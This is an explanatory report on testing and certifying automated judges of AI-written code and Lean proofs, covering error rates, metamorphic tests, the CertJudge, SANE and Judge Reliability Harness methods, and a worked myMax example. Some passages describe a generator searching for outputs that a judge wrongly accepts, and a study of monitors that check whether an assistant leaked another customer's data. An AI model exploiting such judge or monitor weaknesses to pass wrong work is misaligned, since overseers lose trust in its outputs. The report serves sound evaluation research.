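# Validating and certifying automated evaluators of AI-written code and proofs

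## What an automated evaluator is and what certifying one would mean

An automated evaluator is a program that accepts, rejects or scores the output of an AI system. Developers and researchers use them because language models now write code and mathematical proofs faster than people can read them. The evaluator stands in for a human reviewer, so anyone relying on it needs some idea of how often its verdicts are wrong and on what kinds of output. Validating an evaluator means gathering evidence about these errors. Certifying one means guaranteeing, under stated assumptions, that its errors stay within a given bound or that a given output is correct.

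The obvious safeguard is to have a competent person read everything, but careful reading is slow. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) reports anecdotally that colleagues in Miranda's laboratory saw models produce text faster than anyone read it. Readers skimmed and trusted the text, and some students were sure of a finding that they could neither explain nor check for errors. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) reports that labelling a single benchmark, QEDBench, which measures how reliably models grade university-level proofs, took more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading. A team that changes its evaluator's model, prompt or pass mark has a new evaluator, and *Certifying the Judge* argues that collecting fresh human ratings for each one does not scale.

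Careful readers also disagree. In *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), five expert volunteers and collaborators rated, from 0 to 5, how well theorems in AI-written files covered those in human-approved files. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged about 0.50, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell in exact step. Miranda and colleagues also sorted the ratings into a lenient set and a harsh set, which differed by an average of 1.29 points for the same item. Most of what follows uses human judgement as the standard, even though it is noisy.

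Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI outputs that people cannot check one by one, or cannot check unaided. Miranda proposes reducing how much people have to read. Few readers could audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short. If someone writes the statement and proof in a formal language, a machine can check the proof. People then need only check that the formal statement means the same as the informal one, though Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

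### Three kinds of evaluator and one small program

VeriBench is a benchmark in which AI coding agents translate Python programs into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks formal proofs mechanically. One of the examples in its appendix is a Python function that returns the larger of two non-negative integers:

```
def my_max(a: int, b: int) -> int:
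    return b if a <= b else a
```

The benchmark pairs each Python file with a gold reference, a human-approved answer that serves as the standard for comparison. Slightly shortened, the Lean reference for this function is:

```
def myMax (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

example : myMax 7 3 = 7 := by native_decide

theorem max_commutativity (a b : Nat) :
  myMax a b = myMax b a := sorry

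theorem max_idempotent (a : Nat) :
  myMax a a = a := sorry
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and `myMax a b` is the function `myMax` applied to `a` and `b`.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The line that begins with `example` is such a test, and checks that the larger of 7 and 3 is 7. A function that always returned its first argument would pass it. More tests would catch that mistake, but any finite number of them leaves almost all pairs of numbers untried. Miranda and colleagues point out that two well-known coding benchmarks, HumanEval and SWE-bench, needed stronger successors, which exposed bugs in code that had passed the original tests.

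A proof checker deals with statements about all inputs at once. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code generation, describes replacing unit tests with a requirement that the code satisfy a formal specification and come with a machine-checkable proof. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and in Lean it is usually one or more theorems. The part of a theorem before `:=` is its statement, and the part after it is the proof. `max_commutativity` states that the order of the two arguments never matters. `max_idempotent` states that the larger of a number and itself is that number. One can prove commutativity by cases. If `a` is smaller than `b`, both sides of the equation equal `b`; if `b` is smaller, both equal `a`; and if the numbers are equal, swapping them changes nothing.

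The printed file contains no such argument. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts where a proof belongs, so that people can compile unfinished work. Both theorems here are therefore stated but not proved. Miranda and colleagues report that in their main evaluation, on average only about 57% of the theorems in a gold file had a proof free of placeholders. Such files can look misleadingly complete. The example on the benchmark's project page, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, is a file for adding two numbers that compiles, passes two tests and contains a theorem named `correctnessThm`, but has `sorry` in place of every proof.

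A complete proof does not show that the theorem was the right one to prove. To assess that, VeriBench uses a judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to score another system's output. The agent receives only the Python file and writes its own Lean version, and the judge then compares the agent's theorem statements with the gold ones. For example, a candidate file for `myMax` might contain three theorems stating that the result is at least `a`, that it is at least `b`, and that it equals one of the two. None of these looks like either gold theorem, but together they imply both commutativity and idempotence, which are the gold theorems. They are also stronger, because the gold theorems would also hold for a function that returned the smaller number.

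The score this candidate deserves depends on the rubric. Under the one used by the human raters in the VeriBench study, a gold theorem counts as covered if the candidate's theorems imply it. A 5 means that the candidate covers all the gold theorems, and a 0 means that its theorems are vacuous or broken. This candidate therefore earns a 5, while one whose only theorem was `myMax a b = myMax a b`, which is true of any function, earns a 0. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge that produced the benchmark's published scores, rated equivalence rather than coverage, and Miranda and colleagues concede that a strict equivalence measure can lower a candidate's score for stating something stronger than the reference. Anyone who wants to count scoring errors therefore has to choose a rubric first.

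### Counting the errors

An evaluator can pass a wrong output or fail a correct one. Suppose that 1,000 programs arrive, of which 700 are correct and 300 are wrong, and that an evaluator sorts them like this:

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 665 | 30 |
| Evaluator rejects | 35 | 270 |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator passes, here 30 out of 300, or 10%. The false-reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails, here 35 out of 700, or 5%. A single accuracy figure, here 93.5%, combines the two columns, so it doesn't show how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake.

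The false-accept rate is also different from the chance that an accepted output is wrong, which is probably what a user of the accepted code cares about. In the table, that chance is 30 out of 695, or about 4%. If the same evaluator, with the same two error rates, were used on harder tasks where only 100 of 1,000 programs were correct, it would accept 95 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted programs would be wrong.

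A judge that gives scores has no error rates until someone sets a pass mark. Raising the mark lowers the false-accept rate or leaves it unchanged, and tends to raise the false-reject rate. An evaluator that rejects everything has a false-accept rate of zero but is useless, so a buyer learns very little from either rate alone. Measuring either rate also requires knowing which outputs are correct, which again depends on expensive and noisy human labels.

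### Four claims about an evaluator

People who call an evaluator reliable may have any of four claims in mind, and the evidence for one seldom serves for another.

The most modest claim is that one judge is better than another. Supporting it means having both judges score the same human-labeled items and checking whose scores follow the labels more closely. A fairly small set of labels may be enough if the difference between the judges is large. *Certifying the Judge* makes a claim of this sort. It presents its method as support for choosing among judges and disclaims any universal or deployment-time guarantee. That restraint is appropriate, because the best of eight judges might still pass a third of all wrong outputs.

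A rate claim says that a judge errs at most x% of the time on a given kind of input. Supporting it requires a random sample of that kind of input, with labels one can trust. If the true false-accept rate is p, the chance that a judge rejects all of n independently sampled wrong outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that chance falls below 5% once n reaches 299. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-accept rate is at most 1% therefore takes at least 299 wrong outputs, even if the judge rejects all of them. If 30% of outputs are wrong, finding that many requires labelling about 1,000.

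Costs of this size explain the interest in mixing human labels with cheaper ones. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a model's failure rate when human labels are expensive and judge labels may be severely biased. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also covers evaluation with imperfect judges, and reports a significant performance gap between practical methods and an ideal one that uses the judge's exact error characteristics. In both papers, "certification" refers to the failure rate of the model under evaluation, and estimating the judge's errors is a step toward that. A bound obtained by sampling also holds only for inputs like those in the sample, so a new programming language or code-writing model may invalidate it.

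Often, though, the user wants to know about one output, such as whether the program about to go into service is correct. An error rate can't settle that, because the evidence has to concern the output itself. For `myMax`, it would be a proof without `sorry`, checked by the kernel, of a theorem that expresses what the programmer wanted. Who or what wrote the proof would not matter. The result would still apply only to the Lean function. Miranda and colleagues state that their benchmark does not certify the original Python programs, because that would take a further argument connecting Python's behaviour with the Lean model.

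Some statistical methods give a result for each output but still support only a rate claim, not a claim about that single output. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, a study of judges that score summaries of documents, computes a set of plausible scores for each item on a 1-to-5 scale, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right one. A wide set is a useful warning that the item is hard to judge, but the guarantee is an average over items that resemble the calibration data.

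The most demanding claim is that the evaluator will never accept a wrong output, even from a system that searches for whatever the evaluator lets through. If a judge has a false-accept rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a generator that submits 100 wrong attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one accepted. A generator that learns from the rejections could do better. Sampling cannot establish the claim, because the outputs that matter need not resemble anything in the sample. One would need to argue that the evaluator's rules admit only valid proofs and that its code follows those rules. Such an argument is at least conceivable for a small proof-checking kernel, but a language model has no comparable set of rules on which to base one.

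A worst-case guarantee would cover every output an evaluator accepts, while measuring two judges' error rates on the same inputs would show which has the lower rate. Neither result would establish the other. A worst-case guarantee concerns only false accepts, so an evaluator that has one can still be inconvenient to use. For example, a proof checker rejects a correct program until someone supplies a proof.

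### Refuting a judge

Another kind of evidence requires few or no human labels. Every good judge must have certain properties, so a judge that lacks one of them can be ruled out without asking an expert to grade anything. *CertJudge* applies this reasoning through automatic checks that involve identical files, injected bugs, removed specifications and repeated runs.

A sound judge should give full marks to the gold `myMax` file when it is submitted as a candidate and compared with itself, so a judge that gives it 2 out of 5 has failed. Passing this test is necessary, but it does not show that a judge is sound. A program that gives full marks to everything would pass. So would a program that compares two files character by character, even though it would reject the three-theorem candidate, which covers everything in the reference.

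*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* tested whether LLM judges rank summaries consistently. A judge that ranks summary A above B and B above C should also rank A above C, but in 33% to 67% of documents the judges produced at least one cycle by ranking C above A. The average rate of violations was only 0.8% to 4.1%, so the average alone would hide how widespread the problem was. Such cycles cannot reflect any consistent order of quality. A judge can avoid them and still be bad, for example by always favouring the longer summary.

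A failed test is also not always enough to reject a judge. A language model may give the same file different scores on different runs, so a single failure refutes only the claim that the judge never fails. The tester should decide beforehand how many failures are too many. The test must also check a property that every correct judge has. Deleting a theorem from a candidate, for example, should lower its coverage score unless the remaining theorems imply the deleted one. If they do, a judge that leaves the score unchanged is right and the test is wrong.

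Passing a test is still some reason to trust a judge if poor judges usually fail it and good ones usually pass. Finding out how strong a reason requires running the test on a range of judges, including bad ones, and comparing the results with human labels.

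## Writing behavioural tests for a judge

A behavioural test runs a judge on two or more related inputs and checks whether the scores are related as they should be, so the tester does not need to know the right score for any single input. Software engineers have called this metamorphic testing since 1998 and have used it mainly on programs whose right answer nobody knows in advance. For example, someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3 but knows that the function must return the same value for π − 1.3.

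Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. If f is the program under test, and x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, it has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

which means that whenever the inputs stand in one given relation, the outputs must stand in another. The tester usually takes an existing input as x₁ and edits it to produce x₂. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" to one wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase. The two answers cannot both be right, so the pair exposes a fault although neither input has a label.

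Cho and his co-authors collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests. The catalogue shows that the same edit should change the output in some tasks but not in others. For example, changing the tense of a text should change a question-answering system's answer but not a sentiment classifier's output.

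Ribeiro and colleagues applied a related method to language software in 2020 with CheckList, a grid in which people list the capabilities a model needs and write tests for each. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes its three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, and a directional test makes one that should move the output in a known direction. All three types can be used on judges, whose output is a score.

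### CertJudge's four properties, applied to `myMax`

*Certifying the Judge*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Hersch, Miranda, Koyejo and six colleagues, is built around four properties that any judge of Lean files should have. Its abstract names the properties but gives no formulas, and neither does a second abstract for the same method, titled *CertJudge*. The inequalities below are therefore a reconstruction, and the original definitions may differ.

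Let s(c, g) be the score, from 0 to 5, that a judge gives to a candidate file c when comparing it with the gold file g. Let ε be the tolerance for random variation, and δ the smallest decrease in score that counts as a drop.

| Property | Inequality | What the tester does to the file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | s(g, g) ≥ 5 − ε | Submits an exact copy of the gold file |
| Bug monotonicity | s(c with a bug, g) ≤ s(c, g) − δ | Alters the file so that part of it is wrong |
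| Specification monotonicity | s(c without theorem t, g) ≤ s(c, g) − δ | Deletes a theorem |
| Stability | highest s(c, g) − lowest s(c, g) ≤ ε | Runs the judge again, or rewords its prompt |

In CheckList's terms, identity is a minimum functionality test, because the right score is known. The two monotonicity properties are directional expectation tests, and stability is an invariance test.

The margin δ must be greater than zero. If δ were zero, a program that gave every file a 5 would pass all four tests, since its score for a damaged file would be no higher than its score for the original. With any positive δ, that program fails both monotonicity tests.

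The gold file for `myMax` contains two theorems, `max_commutativity` (`myMax a b = myMax b a`) and `max_idempotent` (`myMax a a = a`). An exact copy of the file should get a 5.

For bug monotonicity, the tester could change the right-hand side of the commutativity theorem, so that it reads `myMax a b = myMax a a`. This is false. When `a` is 3 and `b` is 7, the left side is 7 and the right side is 3. Lean would still accept the file, because `sorry` stands in for the proof. The candidate now covers one of the two gold theorems, and its score should fall. (Strictly speaking, a false statement implies everything, including the theorem it replaced. A rubric based on implication therefore has to deny credit to false theorems, or else ask what the theorems would imply about an unknown function.)

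Now suppose the tester puts a bug in the program instead, leaving the theorems alone but swapping the function's two branches so that it returns the smaller number. The test `myMax 7 3 = 7` now fails, but both theorems remain true, because the smaller of two numbers also doesn't depend on their order. The judge that Miranda and colleagues built for VeriBench compares only theorem statements, so its score should stay the same, while a judge that grades the whole file should lower its score. Anyone writing a bug test therefore has to know which parts of the file the judge receives.

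For specification monotonicity, the tester deletes `max_idempotent`. The score should fall because the remaining theorem does not imply the deleted one, since addition is commutative but 3 + 3 is not 3. The inequality gives only the direction of the change, and the right size can vary a great deal. For example, the three-theorem candidate from the previous section states that the result is at least `a`, that it is at least `b`, and that it equals one of the two. Deleting the first theorem halves the coverage. The file still implies idempotence but no longer implies commutativity, because a function that always returned `b` would satisfy the remaining theorems. Deleting the third theorem instead reduces the coverage to zero, because the other two imply neither property.

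The tester can measure stability without making an edit, by running the judge several times on the same pair of files and looking at the spread of the scores. This spread also helps in choosing ε and δ. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the runs are independent, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/3), or about 0.41. A drop of one point between such averages is then fairly good evidence that the judge reacted to the edit, but a drop of half a point is not. The tester should also run the judge as its users do. In the May 2026 version of VeriBench, Miranda and colleagues call the judge three times per item and keep the median score, so the stability of that median matters more than that of a single call.

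Rewording the prompt is a different kind of test because it changes the judge rather than the input. Cho and colleagues kept the prompt fixed within each pair for this reason. If the score changes with the prompt, that does not show which prompt is worse, but results from one may not hold for the other.

*Certifying the Judge* combines the four results into a "variance-aware" trust index, which tracked human ratings across eight judges. Neither abstract gives the formula. A team working only from the abstracts must choose its own edits, margins and weights, so its index may differ from the published one.

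The four properties, at least as the abstracts describe them, can also miss a judge that ignores what the Lean code means. For example, a program could score a candidate by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn it into the gold file. It would give an exact copy full marks, lower the score after any alteration or deletion, and return the same score every time. If every test starts from a copy of the gold file, this program passes all of them with a small enough δ. Hersch and his co-authors included an edit-distance program among their eight judges as a control. To catch it, a behavioural test needs to change the text but keep the meaning, such as by turning `myMax a b = myMax b a` into `myMax b a = myMax a b`, and check that the judge gives both versions the same score.

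### Edits that should leave the score alone

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, combine both kinds of edit. Their harness is an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and it works in four stages:

1. It loads a sample of items from an existing benchmark and converts them to a common format.
2. A language model produces edited versions of each item, and a second model checks that each edit had the intended effect. People can then accept, correct or reject the results.
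3. The judge grades the edited items.
4. The harness counts how often the judge's grade matches the expected one, separately for each type of edit.

A label flip rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. The judge's verdict should flip too. The other edits should not change the grade. They add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the response, or change its length without changing its content. The harness also submits identical items more than once. For judges that grade on a scale, it can write new responses aimed at each grade, to test whether the judge uses the whole scale correctly.

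Dev and colleagues tested the harness on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. None of the four benchmarks involved code. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether a response is harmful. PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains transcripts of agents that received harmful requests. The judges did well on FORTRESS and HarmBench and much less well on PERSUADE, and no judge was reliable across all four. On every benchmark except FORTRESS, average results were lowest for the layout edits. Dev and colleagues therefore suggest that human errors such as typos may affect judges more than changes of meaning do. But their layout edits changed only white space, so the claim about typos is a guess.

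The essay results understate how well the judges graded, because the harness counts a grade as correct only if it matches the expected grade exactly. A judge that gives a 4 instead of a 5 fails the item. Yet the judges' grades correlated with the expected ones at between 0.90 and 0.96, and were off by less than half a point on average. The harness also compares the judge's grade for an edited essay with the target label, so a judge that misgrades the original and gives the paraphrase the same wrong grade fails a test of invariance, even though its grade did not change. A strict metamorphic test would compare the judge's two grades with each other. It would need no label, and it would separate sensitivity to wording from misgrading.

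The samples were also small, with ten items per test on three benchmarks and sixteen on AgentHarm. On AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. On the 16 transcripts edited to add a violation, Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 11 (68.75%), and the other three judges each did so on 14 (87.5%). The 95% confidence intervals (about 41% to 89% and about 62% to 98%) overlap widely. Samples this small can reveal a weakness in a judge, but they are a poor basis for ranking judges.

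The harness applies the same library of edits to every judge, which causes problems for judges of code. Extra indentation is harmless in an essay, but in Python it can change what a program does or stop it from running, because indentation marks where a block begins and ends. A judge that correctly lowered its score for such a file would fail the test.

### Relations written for one scorer

Ludwick and Hsiao make this objection in general terms. Formatting may be irrelevant to a judge that checks facts, but it matters to one that grades professionalism. Added detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage, so a test that lengthens the text can't have the same expected result for both judges.

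The SANE system fixes only six general requirements: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. A language-model agent works out what they mean for a particular scorer. The agent reads the scorer's specification, its code and some typical inputs, then lists the capabilities the scorer needs. Next, it writes recipes, each with an edit and the expected effect on the score, and applies each recipe to real inputs to produce test cases.

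In one example, the scorer measures how toxic a text is, and the agent decides that such a scorer must recognise contempt that contains no swear words. The starting text is a neutral description of a neighbourhood sustainability programme. The edited version adds a remark that a residents' group functions at about the level of a daycare room and should receive its documents in very large print, with pictures. The expected relation is

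s_edited ≥ s_original − ε

so the more insulting text must not receive a clearly lower toxicity score. This is a weak requirement. A scorer that missed the insult entirely and gave both texts the same score would satisfy it, just as a constant judge satisfies the `myMax` inequalities when δ is zero. Other requirements, such as dynamic range, presumably exist to catch scorers of that sort.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness on scorers for five qualities: fluency, coherence, professionalism, toxicity, and whether a summary stays true to its source. Both systems used Claude Opus 5 and the same 1,200 examples, without human review. SANE produced 108 distinct recipes that fitted the scorer's purpose, while the harness produced 7. SANE also produced 3.7 times as many validated groups of tests, and the share of generated tests that were valid was similar for both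 systems. SANE found weaknesses in the scorers for all five qualities, but the harness found none for professionalism or toxicity.

Much of the difference in recipe counts follows from the design, since a fixed library cannot grow when someone adds a scorer. The comparison also left out the human review that Dev and colleagues offer as part of their tool. A second comparison, of 11 judge models that check summaries against their sources, is more informative. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked the models by their scores on SANE's tests and by their performance on FaithBench, a set of summaries with human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852, where 1 would mean identical orders. With the harness's tests in place of SANE's, it was 0.100. This is evidence that the tailored tests measured something relevant, but it covers only one of the five qualities, and Ludwick and Hsiao did not test judges of code.

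VeriBench's judge shows why the recipe has to follow the rubric and not just the subject. Miranda and colleagues described the judge as measuring coverage in May 2026 and equivalence in July. If an edit replaces a gold theorem with a stronger one, the score must not fall under the first description but may fall under the second. The highest average score that any coding agent received from the judge is 0.156 in both versions, so a tester who relied on the metric's name would have written opposite tests for what looks like the same set of scores.

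### Errors that Lean can confirm

In the tests so far, a person or a language model decides whether an edit made the output worse. For formal proofs, Lean can often check this instead. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test reward models, which are judges whose scores guide the training of another model. Each of the benchmark's 250 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem, taken from a set of olympiad-level problems. The judge should prefer the correct proof.

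DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in formal proofs, supplied the correct proofs. The incorrect ones came from five procedures, with 50 pairs each, all of which used Claude Opus 4.5:

| Kind of error | How Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect proof |
|---|---|
| Minimal change | Altered one point in a correct proof, such as swapping two similar hypotheses |
| Misleading explanation | Added comments that defend the faulty reasoning in a failed proof by another model |
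| Python code | Wrote Python that may compute the right answer, where the task requires a Lean proof |
| Forced mistake | Wrote a proof containing an error typical of language models, such as applying the wrong lemma |
| Verbose proof | Wrote a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails |

Except for the Python entries, every incorrect proof had to parse as Lean code but fail type checking, the step in which Lean verifies a proof. Another filter removed proofs with superficial errors, such as a stray symbol. Ulusan and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs, ten of each kind, to confirm that the errors were realistic and took some understanding to spot.

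Each judge was tested in two ways on pairs of proofs, one correct and one incorrect. In the pointwise setting, the judge scores the proofs separately and must give the correct one a strictly higher score. In the pairwise setting, the judge sees both proofs together and must pick the correct one in both orders of presentation. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in both settings, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise. The best model built specifically for proving theorems reached 24.4% in the pairwise setting.

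A judge that guessed at random would pick the correct proof in both orders in 25% of pairs, so the best specialised prover did about as well as chance. A judge that always picked the first proof would get 0%, because it would be wrong in one of the two orders. In the pointwise setting, a tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gave nearly every proof the same score would also get close to 0%. A very low result may reflect position bias, ties or unreadable output rather than a real preference for wrong proofs.

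Labels checked by Lean are far more reliable than labels based on a model's opinion. But Lean checks proofs, and the `myMax` tests change theorem statements that have no proofs. The tester needs a counterexample, such as the pair 3 and 7 above, to confirm that an altered statement is false. To confirm that deleting a theorem weakens the specification, the tester needs a function that satisfies the remaining theorems but violates the deleted one, as addition does for idempotence. These examples are easy to find for `myMax` but may be hard to find for a program with a long specification.

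### When the test is wrong

Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations of their relations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the limits of metamorphic testing on natural language, where automatic edits do not always have the intended effect. Replacing a word with a synonym, for example, sometimes changes the meaning of the sentence. The share of false alarms varied widely between relations, so a tester can keep the reliable ones and drop the rest.

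Ludwick and Hsiao split the validity of a test case into three conditions, each of which can fail in the tests for `myMax`.

The recipe must fit the judge's purpose. A recipe that requires a lower score whenever a candidate's theorem differs from the gold one would suit a judge of exact wording but would be wrong for a judge of coverage.

The edited text must make the change the recipe calls for. Suppose we tell a model to inject a bug, and it changes `if a ≤ b then b else a` to `if a < b then b else a`. The two versions take different branches only when `a` equals `b`, and then both branches return the same number. The edit looks like an off-by-one error, but the function still returns the same result for every input, so a judge that leaves the score unchanged is correct.

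The expected relation must also hold for the particular case. Deleting a property theorem from a VeriBench gold file may not weaken what the file proves. The standard layout states the properties as separate theorems, combines them into a single postcondition, and then states a correctness theorem that every permitted input satisfies the postcondition. The shortened `myMax` file has no correctness theorem, but in a file that has one, that theorem still implies the deleted property, so the score should not fall. To delete the property completely, the tester must also remove it from the postcondition. Hersch and his co-authors do not mention in their two abstracts how their deletions deal with this.

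A test case counts as valid only if all three conditions hold, so the probabilities multiply:

P(valid) = P(recipe fits) × P(edit succeeds, given that) × P(relation applies, given both)

If each step were right 90% of the time, only 73% of the test cases would be valid. For every recipe that fits the scorer, SANE checks a sample of cases and keeps the recipe only if more than half of the sampled cases are valid. It then runs the judge only on the valid cases.

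SANE uses a panel of language models for these checks, which saves labour but means that unvalidated judges decide whether the tests of a judge are sound. Dev and colleagues used human reviewers instead. The reviewers accepted the edited essays and short responses, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that the harness had altered to contain a violation. They corrected only 2 of the 16 altered to satisfy the rubric. Dev and colleagues attribute the high correction rate for violations mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that made the edits, which limited its ability to write harmful behaviour. Without the review, many of the transcripts labelled as violations might not have contained a real one, and a judge that passed them would have been wrongly marked as failing the test.

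A test set can also fail even when every item is valid. If the edits leave a regular trace, a judge can score well by reacting to it. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found such a trace in his own benchmark. The benchmark tests monitors, which are language models that read a transcript and decide whether an assistant gave a user someone else's data. Xu wanted cases in which a single transcript could not reveal the answer. For each of 40 domains, he wrote one value belonging to the user and one belonging to another customer. The two values were supposed to look equally natural. Two frontier language models, acting as judges of the benchmark, independently approved all 40 domains without objection.

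A simple count contradicted them. In 28 of the domains, the two values could be ranked, for instance by size or date, and the foreign value was the larger, higher-tier or later one in 25. If the order had been random, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would have been about 0.000027. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating large or late values as suspicious, without considering whose data they were. Each pair may well look natural on its own, and the bias shows only when many pairs are compared, which may be why two capable judges missed it.

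The repair overturned three of Xu's own findings. He had reported 90% accuracy for models that received the user's true stored value but no rule for comparing it with the transcript. Their accuracy fell to 68.2% on the repaired benchmark because they had been relying on the size of the values. One model that he had described as beyond help rose to 79%, and the apparent finding that reasoning made monitors worse was reversed. In the repaired benchmark, a program draws two different values from a pool of four interchangeable ones and assigns them to the user and the other customer by a coin toss. This guarantees that the value shown in the transcript carries no information about whose it is, so no judge has to check for such a clue.

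FormalRewardBench may also contain superficial clues to which proof is correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote the correct proofs, while Opus 4.5 wrote the entire incorrect entry for three of the five kinds of error. A judge might learn to tell the two models' styles apart without checking any mathematics. The long incorrect proofs and those with misleading comments are meant to catch judges biased towards length and explanation, but a judge biased towards short proofs without comments would do well on those pairs for an equally bad reason. Opus 4.5 was also the highest-scoring judge, and it may have had an advantage in recognising its own errors. These problems affect the minimal changes least, since the two proofs in such a pair are nearly identical.

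The deletion test for `myMax` has the same weakness. Every damaged file is shorter than the original, so a program that counts theorems passes. The tester can fix this by pairing each harmful deletion with a harmless one of similar length. For example, the tester could add a redundant theorem, such as `myMax b a = myMax a b`, to the gold file, then toss a coin to decide whether to delete that theorem or `max_idempotent`. A judge of coverage should lower its score only when `max_idempotent` is deleted, whereas a program that counts theorems lowers it in both cases. Before running any judge, the tester can also check whether file length, number of theorems or number of comments alone predicts which files are damaged. This check takes a few lines of code, much like Xu's count.

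## Whether the tests predict agreement with human experts

A test is worth running only if the judges that pass it agree with experts more closely than the judges that fail it. *Certifying the Judge* looked for this pattern in eight judge configurations. The eight were frontier models with different prompts, weaker baselines, and controls that scored files by edit distance or at random.

Hersch and his co-authors gave each of the eight judge configurations a trust index, which combined its results on the four behavioural tests, and measured its human alignment, or how closely its scores followed people's ratings. They then compared the two resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation was 0.905 with one set of human ratings (pass1), 0.738 with another (pass2), and 0.833 with averaged ratings. *CertJudge* describes these results as "validation-set calibration evidence,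 not a claim of universal reliability".

### How much eight judges can show

For eight judges without ties, the formula for Spearman's correlation reduces to

ρ = 1 − Σd²/84

where d is the difference between a judge's two ranks. The reported values correspond to sums of 14, 8 and 22. A sum of 14 means that no judge's place in the trust index was more than three away from its place by human alignment, because moving one judge four places, and the others to make room, already costs 20. The index therefore made no gross mistake about any of the eight, including the edit-distance program.

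Eight points still leave a lot of room for chance. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which stretches the correlation onto a scale where its error is roughly normal. For 0.833 the steps are:

1. Transform: ½ ln(1.833 / 0.167) ≈ 1.198.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(8 − 3) ≈ 0.447.
3. Take 1.96 standard errors either side: 1.198 ± 0.877, or about 0.32 to 2.07.
4. Transform back with the hyperbolic tangent: about 0.31 to 0.97.

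For the correlation of 0.738, the third step gives 0.946 ± 0.877, which converts to an interval from about 0.07 to 0.95, so the index could be an excellent or a poor guide to human alignment. The method also assumes that the judges are a random sample from some population, and its intervals for rank correlations are somewhat too narrow. The three correlations are not independent evidence, because they all describe the same eight judges.

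Controls can also inflate the correlation. A judge that scores at random should do badly on both measures, and people can avoid it without a trust index. Suppose two of the eight judges were controls, one ranked seventh on both measures and the other eighth. They would contribute nothing to Σd², so the whole sum would come from the other six judges. The last column below shows what the correlation among those six would be.

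| Human ratings | Reported correlation | Approximate 95% interval | Σd² | Correlation among the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.833 | 0.31 to 0.97 | 14 | 0.60 |
| pass1 | 0.905 | 0.55 to 0.98 | 8 | 0.77 |
| pass2 | 0.738 | 0.07 to 0.95 | 22 | 0.37 |

An index that put those two controls last and ordered the other six at random would still score 0.58 on average, though the controls may actually have placed elsewhere. Controls are useful because an index that failed to rank them low would be worthless. But a buyer is usually choosing between two respectable judges, so the relevant correlation is the one without the controls.

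Fitting the weights can also inflate the correlations. *Certifying the Judge* calls its index "one calibrated instantiation" of the four tests and reports the correlations for "that calibration suite", which suggests that the same judges may have been used to set the weights. With four test results and only eight judges, this would matter a great deal. A linear regression fitted to eight random outcomes using four columns of random numbers explains 4/7 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. An index whose weights must all be positive has less freedom, so the inflation would be smaller, but measuring it requires fixing the weights and testing the index on new judges.

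Among the four tests, removing specifications was the best single predictor of human agreement, followed by injecting bugs. Identity and stability were weaker predictors. This order is plausible because an edit-distance program does at least as well as the best language model on identity and stability, while deleting a theorem is much closer to what the raters were scoring, if they used VeriBench's coverage rubric. But with only eight judges, the order of the four correlations is uncertain. A team with time for only one test has some reason to choose removing specifications, but the evidence is too weak to justify dropping the other tests when there is time to run them.

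Raising the lower end of the interval for 0.833 to 0.7 would take nearly 40 judges. Adding judges would require no extra human work, because any number of them can score the same set of files once people have rated it.

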